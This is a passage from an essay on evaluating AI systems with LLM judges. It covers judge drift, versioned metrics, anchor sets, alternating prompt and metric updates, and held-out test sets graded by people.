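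Zhang and Yang provide a good example of the fourth test. They proposed cutoffs for deciding when a team can safely replace a judge, but set them after seeing much of their data. They then froze the cutoffs and applied them to two later replacements. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the cutoffs indicated from 48 graded items that the new judge still worked but its scores needed converting. A larger test confirmed this. Without conversion, the two judges gave different pass/fail verdicts on 33% of the proposals, and conversion reduced this to 19%. That is still a large disagreement, but the cutoffs had worked on data that couldn't have influenced them.

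Pass marks need particular care because a team can move one without rewriting any criterion. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (2026) picked its cutoff from a list of five values before the formal test and never adjusted it afterwards. The cutoff therefore couldn't have been chosen to suit the test results, though it could still have been a poor choice.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to give each metric a version number and store it with every score. Each version should record the criteria, the pass mark, the test cases, the judge model and the code that parses its verdicts. For agents, it should also record the computing resources. In Anthropic's tests, some models began a task by installing software libraries, which worked with plenty of memory but crashed when memory was tight. Models that wrote the mathematical code themselves avoided the problem, so the memory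 limit partly determined which models succeeded.

Versions also let people save their objections for later. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) describes a scheme for labelling what agents do. The researchers froze version 1.0 only when a new batch revealed no missing categories and no recurring disputes. They then saved suggestions for a later version instead of quietly editing the current one. But this keeps a known fault in use until the next version, so a team should probably make an exception for faults that corrupt the prompt.

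A version number doesn't help if the judge changes without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a silent update to GPT-4o reversed the result of a small, eight-run replication. Using a model version fixed to a specific date reduces this risk, but providers eventually withdraw old versions.

Comparing versions also costs money. In one of Wahi's runs, testing the prompts used about 45 million tokens, compared with about 15,000 for diagnosing failures and writing and reviewing edits. Saving the outputs avoids running the agent again, but the new judge still has to read them all.

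An anchor set can detect a change in the judge using fewer resources. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, took a fixed set of items from datasets with existing human ratings and had the current judge regrade them at regular intervals. Because the items and human ratings stay the same, any shift in the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from a change in the judge or from chance. A drop in the scores of new outputs, by contrast, could come from either the judge or the system.

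The set has to be fairly large. When Li replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, 50 anchors detected the change in only 7% of runs. With 200 anchors, checked four times as often, the detection rate was 100% on one dataset and 83% on another. Too few anchors can also lead a team to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system. In a simulation where the judge suddenly became harsher, the method with 50 anchors attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. If both change, Li's rule is designed to report only the judge's change, because the judge's scores can no longer show what happened to the system. The human labels also need to be refreshed if the team's own standard changes.

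Even a large anchor set can give a wrong estimate of how much a judge's scores have shifted. Zhang and Yang found that a newer Gemma judge was harsher by 0.30 standard deviations on their anchors but by only 0.11 on a wider pool of research proposals. It was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding a fixed number of points to the old scores would not reproduce the new ones. The best straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.

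Anchors taken only from old prompts would also fail to catch the harder of the two invented cases. The old outputs score 60 under both metrics, so the anchor average stays the same whether the new judge has learned to accept full names or false claims of fame. SceneGen's frozen items from its first round have the same weakness. The team should keep the original anchors, add a second group of human-graded outputs from each new prompt, and report the two groups separately.

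Another remedy is to change only the prompt or the metric at a time, as DUET does. This makes it easier to see what caused a change in the score, but the outcome can depend on which changes first. In the 60, 60, 60, 80 case, if the prompt is revised first, its score doesn't improve under the old metric, and a strict optimizer discards the revision. If the metric changes first, the old prompt still scores 60, and the same prompt revision then gains 20 points. Depending on the order, alternation can therefore reject a real improvement or accept a false one. It also doubles the number of rounds needed to revise both equally often.

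The people who revise the prompt can also give up control of the metric. Anthropic found that it worked best for a dedicated team to own the core evaluation software while product teams and subject experts contributed most of the tasks and ran the tests. This separation is only partial, because much of the content still comes from people who want their product to do well. Giving a separate owner control of the criteria too would be safer, but that owner may know less about the task and take longer to correct a fault. The owner also needs to tell the prompt team about new rules, which didn't happen with the mechanical checks on prompt edits in Wahi's system.

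In a team of two, one person can own the prompt and the other the metric. This helps little if both follow the same score and want it to rise. The metric's owner could instead review a random sample of passes and failures from several prompts, without knowing which prompt is current.

The strongest check is to have people outside the revision loop grade a final set of new cases. Both the cases and the graders need to be new because, as Wahi points out, new cases can expose memorised answers, and a new evaluator can expose a prompt that scores well only because it suits the old one.

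Such a set takes a lot of work if the expected gain is small. If the two prompts get different verdicts on 14% of posts, a team needs about 900 posts before a gain of 2.5 points is twice its standard error. Grading both prompts' answers takes 30 hours at a minute per output. The team also needs new cases for every final test.

Someone has to check the final cases before the team sets them aside. Nadgir and colleagues started with a pool of 30 tasks, written at the same time as the original CORE-Bench tasks. After examining agents' runs, they removed 12, edited eight and added six, which left the 24 tasks from which they later removed five. Making so many repairs after seeing the results weakens the protection that a reserved set is supposed to give. Anthropic recommends writing a correct answer for every task and confirming that it passes all the graders, which would catch many of these faults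 before any agent attempts the task.
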